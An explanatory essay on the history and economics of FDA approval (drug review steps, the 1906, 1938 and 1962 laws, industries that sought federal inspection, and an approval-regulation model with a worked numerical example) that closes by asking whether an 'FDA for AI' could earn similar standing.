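# How FDA approval became valuable to drug companies, and whether an AI evaluator could earn the same standing

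## What does the FDA approve, and how did it gain the power to refuse?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US federal agency that regulates medicines, medical devices, most foods, cosmetics and tobacco. It can keep a new drug off the market, because a company must test the drug, send the agency the results and receive its approval before the first sale. Approval makes the sale legal and also affects what physicians and patients believe about the drug. Drug companies, which pay for the tests, have at times gone to court to defend the agency's authority. Since 2023, legislators and technology companies have proposed a similar regime for artificial intelligence, often called "an FDA for AI". Whether a body that tests AI models could earn the standing the FDA has with drugs depends in part on what approval is, and the FDA approves only some of the products it regulates.

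### Which products need approval

Congress decides which categories of product the FDA reviews before sale and which it only polices afterwards. The FDA's consumer guide, *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?*, explains how the rules differ between categories.

| Product | What has to happen before sale |
|---|---|
| New drugs; vaccines and other biological products | Approval, on evidence from the maker's tests |
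| High-risk devices, such as mechanical heart valves | Approval, on evidence of safety and effectiveness |
| Moderate-risk devices, such as dialysis equipment | Usually "clearance": the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale |
| Low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors | In most cases, no notice to the agency |
| Food additives | Approval for stated uses, unless experts generally recognise the ingredient as safe |
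| Infant formula | A submission at least 90 days ahead; the agency can object but does not approve |
| New tobacco products | Authorisation, under a separate public health standard |
| Dietary supplements | No approval; 75 days' notice for certain new ingredients |
| Cosmetics | No approval, except for most colour additives |
| Drugs that a pharmacist mixes for an individual patient | No approval |

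Authorisation to sell a tobacco product means that the applicant has met the legal requirements, but the FDA warns that authorisation does not make the product safe or "FDA approved". Infant formula needs no FDA approval but is still closely regulated. The agency inspects every infant formula plant at least once a year and analyses samples, and a manufacturer must recall a formula that the agency finds to be adulterated and a risk to health.

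### How a new drug reaches the market

When a company has a compound that it hopes will treat high blood pressure, the company tests it and the FDA judges the results. Testing begins in the laboratory and in animals, and most drugs tested in animals never reach a human trial, according to the FDA's introduction to drug review. Etzel (2026) reported in *Trump health agencies fast-track end to animal testing* that in September 2026 the Trump administration was moving to replace animal tests with technological models.

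Before giving the compound to people, the company files an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for each trial. FDA reviewers then have 30 days to let the trials begin or impose a "clinical hold", according to *Step 3* of the agency's public guide to drug development. They can impose a hold if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or the investigators lack qualifications. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments on the trial's design, which the company may ignore as long as the trial meets federal standards.

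The trials come in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people over several months to learn how much of it the body tolerates. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. It yields more safety data but is too small to establish a benefit. Phase 3 tests whether the drug works, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and supplies most of the evidence on side effects. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third. If each figure applies only to drugs that passed the previous phase, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three.

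The company then submits a new drug application (NDA), which contains the reports of all its studies, from the animal work onwards, and a proposed label. According to the FDA's twelve-step outline of the process, the agency has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. FDA's *Step 4* gives a further six to ten months for the decision on approval. Companies pay user fees towards this work in return for time targets. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists each evaluate their own part of the application, and a senior official decides. In difficult cases the agency may first consult a committee of outside experts. It usually follows their advice but doesn't have to.

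The FDA checks the evidence for a drug because it comes from the company that wants to sell it. Inspectors go to the clinics that ran the trials and compare what the investigators reported with medical records and laboratory results, looking for invented or omitted data. The agency has said it conducts 300 to 400 of these inspections a year and finds serious violations in about 3% of them. Other inspectors visit the factory, because a drug's chemistry can change when a company moves from trial batches to full production. The company has to show that the drug it will sell is the same as the one it tested.

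A review ends either in approval or in a "complete response letter", which gives the agency's reasons for not approving the application in its current form. The company can correct the faults and resubmit, ask for a hearing or withdraw. Approval means reviewers have concluded that a drug's benefits appear to outweigh its known risks for a stated use. It doesn't mean the drug is free of risk, since "No drug is absolutely safe," in the FDA's words. The agency and the company then agree on the label, which describes the approved use and the basis for the approval. A drug that disappoints as a treatment for one disease may still be approved for another. Researchers first studied zidovudine, or AZT, as a cancer drug in the 1960s, with disappointing results, and the FDA approved it in 1987 to treat AIDS.

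The FDA keeps monitoring drugs after they go on sale, because trials can miss rare side effects. One that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear among 3,000 volunteers. The agency therefore collects reports of harm, and companies may run further studies, known as Phase 4. For some drugs against life-threatening illness, the FDA accepts more uncertainty when it approves them. Under "accelerated approval", a company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory sign that probably predicts a benefit to the patient. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug Gleevec this way after three large Phase 2 studies showed that it could sharply reduce the number of cancerous cells in blood and bone marrow. The company must continue testing, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if later studies do not confirm the early result.

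### Three laws: 1906, 1938 and 1962

For the first three decades of federal drug regulation, officials could not block a drug before it went on sale. The Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, the FDA's predecessor, enforced the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which regulated drugs through their labels. According to *Part I* of the FDA's account of its legal history, a drug had to meet the strength and purity standards of the official reference books or state on its label how it differed. The label also had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients the drug contained, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. Officials could seize a drug that broke these rules and prosecute the people responsible, but only once it was in commerce.

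Even the power over labels had a large gap. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress amended the law the following year, but the government now had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, and the bureau lost several cases against egregious products. Banbar, a worthless "cure" for diabetes, stayed on the market. By the 1930s FDA staff had put it in an exhibition of dangerous or useless goods, all of them legal, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors".

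A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stuck in Congress for years when, in September 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, which no law required it to test. Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", and patients, many of them children with sore throats, began to die of kidney failure.

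The elixir killed 105 people, according to Wax (1995), *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* lists 71 adults and 34 children. The toll could have been far higher, but almost the whole FDA field force of 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining stock, using sales slips and salesmen's memories. With state and local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that the company had made and distributed. The FDA had a narrow legal ground for seizing the product, which was that its label was false. The word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained no alcohol. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery.

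The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act became law in June 1938. It required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to the FDA's *Part II*, and gave the agency express authority to inspect factories and seek court injunctions. But the FDA's power to refuse a drug was still weak. Under the 1938 text, an application took effect automatically after sixty days unless the government intervened, so delay favoured the company.

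Reformers had drafted a bill long before anyone died from the elixir, and by Ballentine's account most of the disputes over it were already settled. The deaths changed when the bill passed and led Congress to add the section on new drugs, to prevent a repetition. The case therefore only partly fits the common view among scholars of regulation that new regulatory laws follow tragedies. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) examines that argument through this Act.

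Much the same happened in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, covering issues such as high prices and drugs of doubtful benefit, and his proposals met strong opposition. Then news broke that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept the agency from approving the drug, but American doctors had still handed out samples because the FDA had almost no control over drugs in trials.

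The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Congress passed that year, went well beyond the problem that thalidomide had exposed. FDA's *Part III* lists the new powers. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to assess the effectiveness of every drug introduced since 1938, a period in which it had received some 13,000 applications. The agency gained wider access to company records and stricter control over trials, which now required patients' informed consent. No new drug could go on sale until the FDA had explicitly approved it. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the 1938 safety law had been enough to keep it out of American pharmacies. The requirement to prove effectiveness came from Kefauver's older complaint, and the disaster led Congress to pass it.

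From 1906 the agency could act against false labels, from 1938 it could stop unsafe drugs before they were sold, and from 1962 it could also refuse drugs that were harmless but ineffective. The 1962 change meant that buyers could read approval as a finding that the drug works.

### Approval, certification, licensing and inspection

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. Both the testing and the decision are necessary. Requiring firms to test and publish the results doesn't let the regulator refuse a product, and restrictions on who may enter a market may not involve any experiments. The paper argues that each power strengthens the other. Regulators can set detailed rules for trials largely because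 they will need the results to make their decision, and a firm tests more when it must satisfy a demanding regulator.

Certification is a statement by an inspector that something meets a standard. When it is voluntary, a seller can trade without it. Czopek (2025), in *A product says it’s ‘FDA approved,’ ‘FDA registered’ or ‘FDA certified.’*, found only one official FDA certification, which clinics need in order to perform mammograms. Sellers still print "FDA certified" on other goods, sometimes with a forged certificate, a practice that the agency said grew during the COVID-19 pandemic.

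A licence permits a person or firm to carry on an activity. American states license physicians, for example, but the FDA does not approve them. A licence may depend on tests of a product, or instead on an examination or a fee. The word is especially ambiguous in AI policy, because some of the proposals that Carpenter and Ezell survey would license developing a model, while others would license releasing one or operating a large data centre.

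An inspection is a visit to check whether a site follows the rules. The FDA inspects drug factories but does not approve them independently of the products they make, and a clean inspection is not evidence that a drug works. Registration proves even less, since a company that advertises an "FDA registered facility" is saying only that the agency has its paperwork.

Calls for an "FDA for AI" can mean any of these. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which AI models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The administration was responding to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’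 AI security executive order*. The analogy appeals because, if attackers can use a model on the day of its release, a regulator who acts only afterwards may be too late to prevent harm, like the inspectors who chased the elixir. But Hassett overstated what the FDA does, since the agency weighs a drug's benefits against its known risks for a stated use and doesn't prove any drug safe outright. The administration soon retreated. Officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press recounted, and in the order that followed in June, the government only asks companies for up to 30 days to assess a model before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

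## Why did some producers ask for federal inspection?

Between 1902 and 1945, several American industries asked for federal inspection or volunteered for it once Congress made it available. They usually did so because they feared a worse alternative, such as the government making the product itself or inspectors continuing to seize their goods. Many other producers resisted inspection, which cost them money and gave officials grounds to close their factories.

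### Vaccine makers and the threat of public production

The Biologics Control Act of 1902 covered vaccines, serums and similar medicines that come from living things. The two most important at the time were smallpox vaccine, which producers grew on calves, and diphtheria antitoxin, which they took from the blood of horses injected with diphtheria toxin. Both companies and city health departments supplied these products. New York City made smallpox vaccine from 1876 and began distributing antitoxin in January 1895. By 1896, at least five companies were also selling antitoxin.

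In the autumn of 1901, the St. Louis health department distributed diphtheria antitoxin from a horse that had developed tetanus. Its earlier stock had run out, so staff sent out the new serum without testing it on guinea pigs, and thirteen children died. In Camden, New Jersey, about eighty people developed tetanus soon after smallpox vaccination, and eleven died. The local board of health found no contaminated vaccine, but nearly all of the vaccine had come from one company, H.K. Mulford of Philadelphia, and many people still suspected the company. Some parents elsewhere began refusing antitoxin for their children. In Chicago, diphtheria deaths rose by a third that November.

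Doctors and officials discussed two remedies, which were for government to inspect the companies or to take over their work. A Boston medical journal argued that states and large cities should make vaccine, and in June 1902 the Massachusetts board of health recommended that the state produce it and give it away. The companies had already faced such competition from the Department of Agriculture, which was giving farmers free vaccine against blackleg, a disease of cattle and sheep. The department continued even after Parke, Davis & Co. of Detroit objected and Senator James McMillan of Michigan wrote on the company's behalf that the department "should no more distribute serum than it should distribute pitch-forks".

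A federal licence could reassure the public while leaving production in private hands. In April 1902 John Spooner, one of four Republicans who controlled the Senate, introduced a licensing bill, which went to a committee that McMillan chaired. Congress passed it in June with no hearings, no floor debate and no recorded vote. The same Senate leaders blocked the general food and drug bill, which some industries opposed, until 1906. The evidence that the companies were behind the 1902 bill is circumstantial, because the responsible agency's files on it are missing from the archives. But a Congress so hostile to regulating business would probably not have hurried the bill through unless the companies wanted it. Weeks after it became law, Parke-Davis wrote to the agency that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us" and listed requirements it hoped to see, including expert staff, sanitary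 buildings and thorough tests before release.

Under the Act, nobody could sell these products across state lines unless they came from an establishment with a federal licence, renewed every year. The label had to show the licence number and an expiry date. The Hygienic Laboratory, part of what became the Public Health Service, inspected the establishments. Its successor, the National Institutes of Health, did this work until the FDA took over in 1972, according to the FDA's *The History of Biologics Regulation*.

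Some of the larger firms' rivals did badly under inspection. In the first round, inspectors visited ten plants. They recommended six for a licence and refused the other four, two of which corrected their faults and passed a second inspection. Several other producers closed rather than let the inspectors in.

Officials at first believed that the Act gave them no power to refuse a licence to a product that was clean but useless. To keep worthless medicines from carrying a government licence number, they interpreted the Act narrowly and licensed few kinds of product. Antitoxin companies and the pharmacists' association wanted the government to do more. They asked for an official standard for measuring antitoxin strength, and the agency began to supply one in April 1905. Bacterial contamination of vaccines fell greatly under the Act, and the sore arms that had often kept people from work after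 vaccination became unusual.

### Food firms, Harvey Wiley and the 1906 Act

Food companies were also early supporters of the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which let officials prosecute sellers of adulterated or falsely labelled goods. *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels*, by the FDA historian Janssen (1981), describes the pure food movement of the 1870s as originally a trade movement. Makers of established foods were losing sales to substitutes such as glucose, oleomargarine and "lard" made from cottonseed oil. They also faced a different law in each state, and one packer complained that "we have to manufacture differently for every state". *Industry invites regulation* (Barkan, 1985) reports that by 1906 most industries were planning for a federal law, which they hoped would make their products competitive again in weak markets at home and abroad.

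By then Congress had been rejecting such bills for 27 years. Harvey Wiley, the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist from 1883, kept pressing for a law and brought other groups into the campaign. According to the FDA, his coalition included state food and drug officials, the national associations of physicians and pharmacists, and the General Federation of Women's Clubs. Wiley credited the club women with turning public opinion. He was also good at publicity. In 1902 he recruited young men to eat food treated with measured doses of borax, formaldehyde and other preservatives, and newspapers made this "Poison Squad" famous.

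Historians disagree about how far Wiley was serving the public. Coppin and High, in their history of the Act, argue that he was secretly allied with firms that stood to gain from regulation, and that he then enforced the law selectively. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, point to several motives. Some producers wanted an advantage over their competitors, while reformers wanted to reduce buyers' uncertainty about quality. Crusading journalists and their allies in government strongly influenced when the law passed. Law and Libecap also found that the law's backers didn't benefit as they had expected, because they couldn't shape the agency that enforced it or the legal setting in which that agency worked.

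Even an ally inside the bureau could be overruled. Harris (1911) noted in *Letter to the Editor* that Wiley's superiors had reversed his views on whisky, glucose and benzoic acid, a preservative. Harris was a publicist who thought Wiley unqualified, so his judgement of Wiley is worth little, but the reversals mattered to firms that made or competed with these products.

The makers of patent medicines fought the bill. These remedies were sold directly to the public, often as cures for almost any illness, and some contained opium, morphine or cocaine not listed on the label. Their makers were the largest advertisers in the country, and Janssen reports that many of them, like many whiskey distillers, expected federal regulation to put them out of business. Their trade association warned that if the government could regulate drugs by their therapeutic value, it might as well "regulate traffic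 in theology", according to American Heritage's *Doctor Wiley and His Poison Squad*. They opposed state laws too. When Massachusetts considered a bill requiring each medicine's formula on its label, with a fine of 50 cents for every package without one, the notice *Bill Regulating Patent Medicines* (1904) predicted that the industry would fight it vigorously. Unlike an antitoxin company, which could hope that inspectors would find its product clean, the seller of a secret opium tonic had no such reason to want its contents known.

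### "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act"

After they had lost, many of these firms found a use for the law. A manufacturer could guarantee that its goods complied with the 1906 Act, and the government recorded the guarantee under a serial number. Officials could use the number to identify whom to pursue if the guarantee was false, and the guarantee helped to protect shopkeepers who had sold the goods in good faith. The manufacturer then printed the number on its labels with the words "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act". Buyers took this phrase for a federal mark of quality, but the Act had created no such mark. The guarantee came from the manufacturer alone, and no official had to test the product before the phrase went on the label.

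The phrase soon moved from labels into advertising. *Coca-Cola Guaranteed Under What?* (Munsey, 2004) reproduces a 1907 magazine advertisement that ends "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drug Act, June 30th, 1906, Serial 33324". Two years later, Wiley accused the Coca-Cola Company of breaking the Act, and federal agents seized forty barrels and twenty kegs of its syrup on the way to Chattanooga. The makers of Garfield Tea, a laxative, also told newspaper readers that their product brought good health, and then that it was guaranteed under the law.

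In *Guaranteed under the Food and Drug Act!*, the pharmacist Lloyd (1912) recalled that buyers immediately took that phrase as a government promise that a product was everything its maker claimed. Officials changed the wording to correct this, but people kept believing it. By 1912, Lloyd wrote, the phrase was on nearly every food and drug product in the country. He quoted the *Journal of the American Medical Association*'s complaint that "the most pernicious humbug" now carried the guarantee, and called on the government to ban the phrase. He had opposed it from the start because he thought dishonest sellers would exploit any official-sounding word, whether "guaranteed", "licensed" or "allowed".

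Accounts differ on how the phrase disappeared. Munsey writes that the government stopped such advertising as soon as it found out, which is hard to reconcile with what Lloyd saw five years after the Coca-Cola advertisement. The Society for Historical Archaeology's *Bottle Typing/Diagnostic Shapes*, a guide to dating old bottles, places the phrase on medicine labels from 1907 until the early or middle 1910s. The guide also describes the phrase as compulsory, but Lloyd knew of a manufacturer that had never used it.

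That manufacturer's experience makes it less certain that the phrase was worth much. Lloyd shows that buyers misread it, so people can trust a seal even when no testing supports it. But he doesn't show that they paid more for goods that carried it, and the one firm that left it off reported no complaints from customers. Sellers may have used the phrase mainly because they feared its absence would look suspicious. Once almost every bottle carried it, it could no longer help buyers choose between them.

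### A weak bureau and the shrimp canners

*How do Regulators Regulate?* (Law, 2006), a study of how the 1906 Act was enforced from 1907 to 1938, starts from the argument that the agency had limited ability to deter violations. One reason was that cases over false cures required proof of fraud. Another, according to Janssen's history, was that judges found nothing in the Act that made the agency's food standards binding, so sellers could pass off a mixture of water, glucose, grass seed and colouring as fruit jam.

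Wiley had relied on the courts. Walter Campbell, whom he hired in 1907 and who ran enforcement for 37 years, thought there were other proper ways to get companies to comply. Carl Alsberg, Wiley's successor as head of the bureau, centred his policy on research, education and cooperation with local officials.

Shrimp packers had something to gain from cooperating with federal inspectors. In the early 1930s, inspectors seized and condemned hundreds of samples of spoiled shrimp from the Gulf and South Atlantic coasts. Congress responded in June 1934 with an amendment that let seafood packers apply for inspection. The version it passed the following year (U.S. Congress, 1935) let inspectors examine both the food and how the plant produced it, and packers that complied could put a mark of compliance on their cans. Anyone who forged the mark faced up to a year in prison or a fine of $1,000 to $5,000.

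Three canneries in Biloxi, Mississippi, were the first to ask for federal inspection, which began there in September 1934. The Fish and Wildlife Service's *Shrimp Packing Industry in the South Atlantic and Gulf States* reports that 22 plants took part in the first season and packed about 300,000 of the industry's 1.1 million cases, or 27%. The next season, 39 plants packed 90% of the industry's cases under inspection. Their cans carried the words "Production Supervised by the U. S. Food and Drug Administration".

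To use those words, the plants had to put up screens against insects, replace wooden tables and tanks with metal ones, and fit their pressure cookers with devices that regulated and recorded the cooking. They could not let shrimp wait between stages of packing. At first they also paid the whole cost of inspection. By the time Congress began contributing $40,000 a year, in the 1936–37 season, nine-tenths of the pack was already under inspection, so most of the industry had decided that supervision was worth its full price.

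The canners' reasons for paying for inspection are less clear. The mark could reassure shoppers, but inspection also made seizures much less likely. The FDA told packers that prosecution and seizure would be "unnecessary" if a plant followed the rules, though it kept the power to do both. A canner that had lost several shipments to seizure might have paid for inspection just to avoid losing more.

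### Insulin and penicillin

With insulin, the request came mostly from the professions that used and dispensed the drug. Too small a dose can put a diabetic into a coma and too large a dose can cause shock, so every vial has to be of the stated strength. Until 1941 a committee at the University of Toronto ensured this through the university's patents. It licensed the manufacturers, and each lot was tested for strength twice, once by the maker and once in Toronto. One of the patents was due to expire on 23 December 1941. Grant, who ran the FDA's insulin branch in the 1950s, explains in *Certification of Insulin* that after that date the agency could only have collected vials already on the market, tested them slowly and gone to court over the bad ones.

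The American Medical Association and the trustees of the *United States Pharmacopeia*, the official reference book of drug standards, looked for a way to keep the old controls. Campbell, by now Commissioner of Food and Drugs, suggested that the *Pharmacopeia* set up its own testing laboratory. The trustees declined and proposed instead that Campbell certify each lot, which required a new law. The House received a bill on 16 December, both chambers had passed it by the 19th, and the President signed it on the 22nd, the day before the patent expired.

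The U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1941) barred the sale of insulin from any batch without a federal certificate or release. Each batch had to meet standards that would ensure "safety and efficacy of use". Companies did not have to prove that new drugs in general were effective until 21 years later. In 1945 Congress applied similar batch testing to penicillin, according to BioPharm International's *Biologics Oversight Challenges Federal Regulators*.

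Insulin makers paid for the certification programme through fees. In the mid-1950s the FDA charged $50 to certify a batch of up to 50,000 vials, and about $1,200 when it had to test a sample's strength on rabbits. Since the programme began, the fees had averaged less than three-tenths of a cent per vial. The makers had largely suggested the tests and standards themselves. "The industry sets its own standards," Grant wrote, and the FDA enforced them. Refusals were rare because a company normally finished its own tests before sending in a sample. The FDA never traced a complaint about certified insulin to a faulty batch.

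### Proof of quality, or a burden on rivals?

These cases support two explanations of why a firm would want an inspector. Careful producers may have had no other way to prove their quality to buyers, who could not test a vaccine or a sealed can. Or large producers may have wanted rules that they could afford and small ones could not. The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict that established firms will ask for strict standards and that some of their competitors will close.

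The two explanations for producers' support predict different changes in prices, sales and plant closures. If inspection works by reassuring buyers, people should buy more of the product even if it costs more, and the plants that close should be the dirty ones. If it works by removing competitors, prices should rise while people buy less, and small plants should close even when their products are sound. Testing this would require sales and price data from before and after each law, and each plant's size and contamination record.

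For vaccines and antitoxins, the surviving evidence gives some support to both explanations. Parke-Davis wanted the strictest possible rules and several rivals closed, as the second explanation predicts. In 1904 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* complained of an "antitoxin trust" that had supposedly raised the price of diphtheria antitoxin to unreasonable levels. But the contamination was real, since the Hygienic Laboratory had found "immense numbers of bacteria" when it tested vaccine from various makers before the law passed. The plants that closed to avoid inspection left no inspection results, so no one can say how many of them deserved to close. Fear of public production is better documented as a motive for the bill than either explanation. The Act did not remove that threat, since Massachusetts went on to expand its own production.

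The insulin case is similarly ambiguous. Certification began just as a patent expired, when new competitors might have entered the market. It held them to standards that the existing makers had largely suggested, which would have suited those makers. But the standards continued a system that physicians already valued, and fees of a fraction of a cent per vial can hardly have kept anyone out.

Fruit and vegetable canners are the clearest example of producers using a federal label against their rivals. According to the FDA's history of food standards, most of them opposed grade labels on all canned goods because they believed housewives would then want only the top grade. But they also worried about competition from truly low-grade brands, and in 1930 they persuaded Congress to require substandard cans to carry the words "below U.S. standard, low quality but not illegal". The canners thus avoided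 grades on their own products. The warning was still accurate, so it could inform shoppers as well as hurt competitors.

Shrimp fits the second explanation least well. Inspection was voluntary, so a small cannery that could not afford it could go on selling without the mark. The largest plants also don't seem to have joined first. The 22 plants in the first season packed an average of about 14,000 cases each. If the next season's total was again around a million cases, the 39 plants then under inspection averaged about 23,000, which suggests that many of the bigger canneries joined late. This comparison is rough because inspection in the first season may have covered only part of some plants' output. A better test would be whether cans bearing the FDA's name sold for more than cans without it.

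## How can a power to refuse products increase demand for them?

People may hold back from buying a product because they can't tell whether it is any good. If the tests a regulator requires remove some of that doubt, people may buy more of the products that it allows. Refusing products also leaves buyers with fewer to choose from, and the tests cost money, so critics of such rules expect prices to rise and people to buy less.

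### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how buyers' ignorance can drive good products out of a market. He called it a market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. Suppose half the bottles of maple syrup in a town are pure and half contain cheap glucose. A pure bottle costs $8 to make and is worth $10 to a shopper. An adulterated bottle costs $3 to make and is worth $4. Shoppers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $7, the average value. The makers of pure syrup would lose at least a dollar on every bottle, so they stop selling it. Once shoppers realise only adulterated syrup is left, they pay no more than $4. Pure syrup is no longer sold, even though many shoppers would have paid $9 for it and its makers would have earned a profit at that price.

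Glucose made it easier to cheat buyers of maple syrup in the late nineteenth century, according to Law. Sellers' fear of losing customers can prevent some cheating of this kind. A shopper who finds a canned soup tasteless can buy another brand next week. Economists call such a product an experience good, because buyers learn its quality by using it. With a "credence good", buyers may not know the quality even after using it, so they can't punish a seller who cheated them. Law counts the therapeutic merits of medicines as a credence quality. A patient who recovers after taking a pill might have recovered without it.

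A regulator that can detect the glucose can ban the adulterated bottles or make their sellers declare it on the label. Pure syrup can then sell for up to $10. The rule benefits both the makers of pure syrup and the shoppers who want it. Law therefore warns against treating producers' support for a regulation as proof that it harms buyers.

### How a veto makes a firm test more

In Akerlof's argument, the regulator helps by removing bad products or exposing them. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010) argue in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* that approval regulation can raise demand even if it hardly improves the quality of what is on sale. Firms have to test their products to get them approved, and buyers can use the results to judge quality. The confidence effect is the rise in use that occurs because buyers are less uncertain about quality.

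An earlier version of the article, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), sets out the mathematics. The model has two players, a firm and a regulator. The firm has one product, whose true quality is a number *x* between 0 and 1. Each test of the product succeeds with probability *x*. Neither player ever learns *x* exactly, so both must estimate it.

The model represents the firm's knowledge as if it had already seen *n* trials of the product, of which *θ* were successes. In mathematical terms, its belief about *x* follows a Beta distribution, which has these properties:

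- expected quality = *θ*/*n*
- variance = *θ*(*n* − *θ*) / (*n*²(*n* + 1))

The variance measures how far the true quality is likely to lie from the estimate, and it tends to shrink as trials accumulate. A product is one of two types, and the better type has one more past success than the worse. The firm knows which type it has. The regulator knows *n* but not *θ*, and initially believes with probability *p* that the product is the better type.

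The firm moves first and can test the product, submit it for approval or withdraw it. It can run up to two tests, one at a time, and the regulator sees every result. The firm pays for each test and for submitting. If it submits the product, the regulator approves or refuses it.

An approved product of quality *x* earns the firm *x*, and a refused or withdrawn one earns nothing. The regulator gains *x* − *k* from an approval and nothing from a refusal, so it approves a product only when it expects the quality to be at least *k*. This threshold could reflect, for example, a society's fear of a product disaster.

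Without a regulator, the firm in this model would sell the product untested. Even a product with low expected quality earns something, so the firm would sell it even after a failed test, and the test would waste money. If a regulator can veto the product and its expected quality without testing is below *k*, the firm earns nothing unless it can produce better evidence, so it pays for a test. Neither player values information for its own sake. They disagree only about how good a product has to be, which is enough to produce more testing.

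The model leaves out one reason an unregulated firm might test anyway, which is to persuade buyers. In the model, the firm's earnings depend on the product's true quality and on approval, but not on what buyers believe before they try it. A firm that could charge more for a well-tested product would have some reason to test on its own, so the veto may add less than it does in the model.

### A worked example

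Suppose that *n* is 10, the better product has had four successes and the worse product three, and the regulator's threshold *k* is 0.41. A new test adds one to the number of trials and, if it succeeds, one to the number of successes. The expected quality of the two products then depends on the test results as follows.

| New test results | Better product (*θ* = 4) | Worse product (*θ* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
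| None | 4/10 = 0.40 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| One success | 5/11 = 0.45 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| One failure | 4/11 = 0.36 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| One success and one failure | 5/12 = 0.417 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Two successes | 6/12 = 0.50 | 5/12 = 0.417 |

Without a test, even the better product falls just short of the 0.41 threshold. One successful test raises it to 0.45, while the worse product reaches only 0.36. If the better product fails its first test, its maker can test it again, and a success then raises it to 0.417, still above the threshold.

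Testing reduces uncertainty about a product without making it better. Before its first test, the better product has an expected quality of 0.40. The test has a 40% chance of raising that to 5/11 and a 60% chance of lowering it to 4/11, which averages out at 0.40. After one success and one failure, the variance of the product's quality has fallen from 0.0218 to 0.0187, about 14%, while its expected quality has barely changed.

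The regulator cannot tell the two products apart, although the example has so far assumed that it can. It sees only the test results, so it has to judge by the average of the products that could have produced them. Suppose it starts by thinking the two types equally likely. A success is more likely to come from the better product, so after one success the regulator puts the probability of the better type at 4/7. The average expected quality is then 0.416, just above the threshold, and the regulator approves. It therefore also approves the worse product after one success, although that product's maker knows that its expected quality is only 0.36.

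If the regulator had started with only a 25% probability of the better type, the average after one success would have been 0.39. The regulator could then require a second test. It would still refuse some products with one success and one failure, chosen at random, because approving them all would encourage makers of worse products to apply. These refusals would also turn away some better products. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, a regulator in this position makes both kinds of error, approving some products it would reject with full knowledge and rejecting some it would approve.

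### Why less uncertainty raises use

Cautious buyers prefer well-tested products because they dislike uncertainty. Carpenter and colleagues wanted to show that a power to refuse products can increase demand even when buyers aren't cautious. They therefore assume that buyers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about a product's expected benefit and would accept a gamble as readily as a certain benefit equal to the gamble's average.

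In this model of the market, each buyer uses one product at a time, learns about it from experience and can switch to the next-best alternative. Buyers are reluctant to give up a product because going back to it later will be worth less. For example, a physician may have a patient who is doing tolerably on an old blood-pressure drug. A new drug may be better, but if little is known about it, the physician will wait for clearer signs that the old one is failing before making a change that is hard to undo. Trials that reduce uncertainty about the new drug let the physician switch sooner.

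This result depends on switching drugs involving some loss. If the physician could try the new drug and return to the old one without loss, uncertainty would be a reason to try it, because the physician could keep using the new drug if it turned out to be better and switch back otherwise. The argument therefore applies best when switching products is hard to reverse.

Three predictions follow from the model. Buyers may switch sooner to a tested product than to an untested one that looks slightly better at first. Even a little testing can have a large effect, because the earliest results reduce uncertainty the most. Buyers should also respond more readily to price, because they have less reason to fear that a cheaper product is worse. This last prediction is a reason to doubt that approval helps only established firms, since a rival with a cheaper approved product could take their customers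 more easily.

### What the argument assumes

In the model, the regulator sees the tests, the tests are unbiased, and neither side can know the results in advance. If a firm could hide its failures or design a test that it was sure to pass, a success would mean much less. Tests of AI models may not meet these conditions. The product in the model also stays the same from the first test to the last sale, whereas developers may change an AI model after release.

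Buyers must be able to learn the results and must believe them. Both are assumptions of the model, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that published trial results often fail to reach the physicians and patients who choose between drugs. They suggest public registries of trials and visits to physicians by advisers who have no drug to sell and would explain the evidence.

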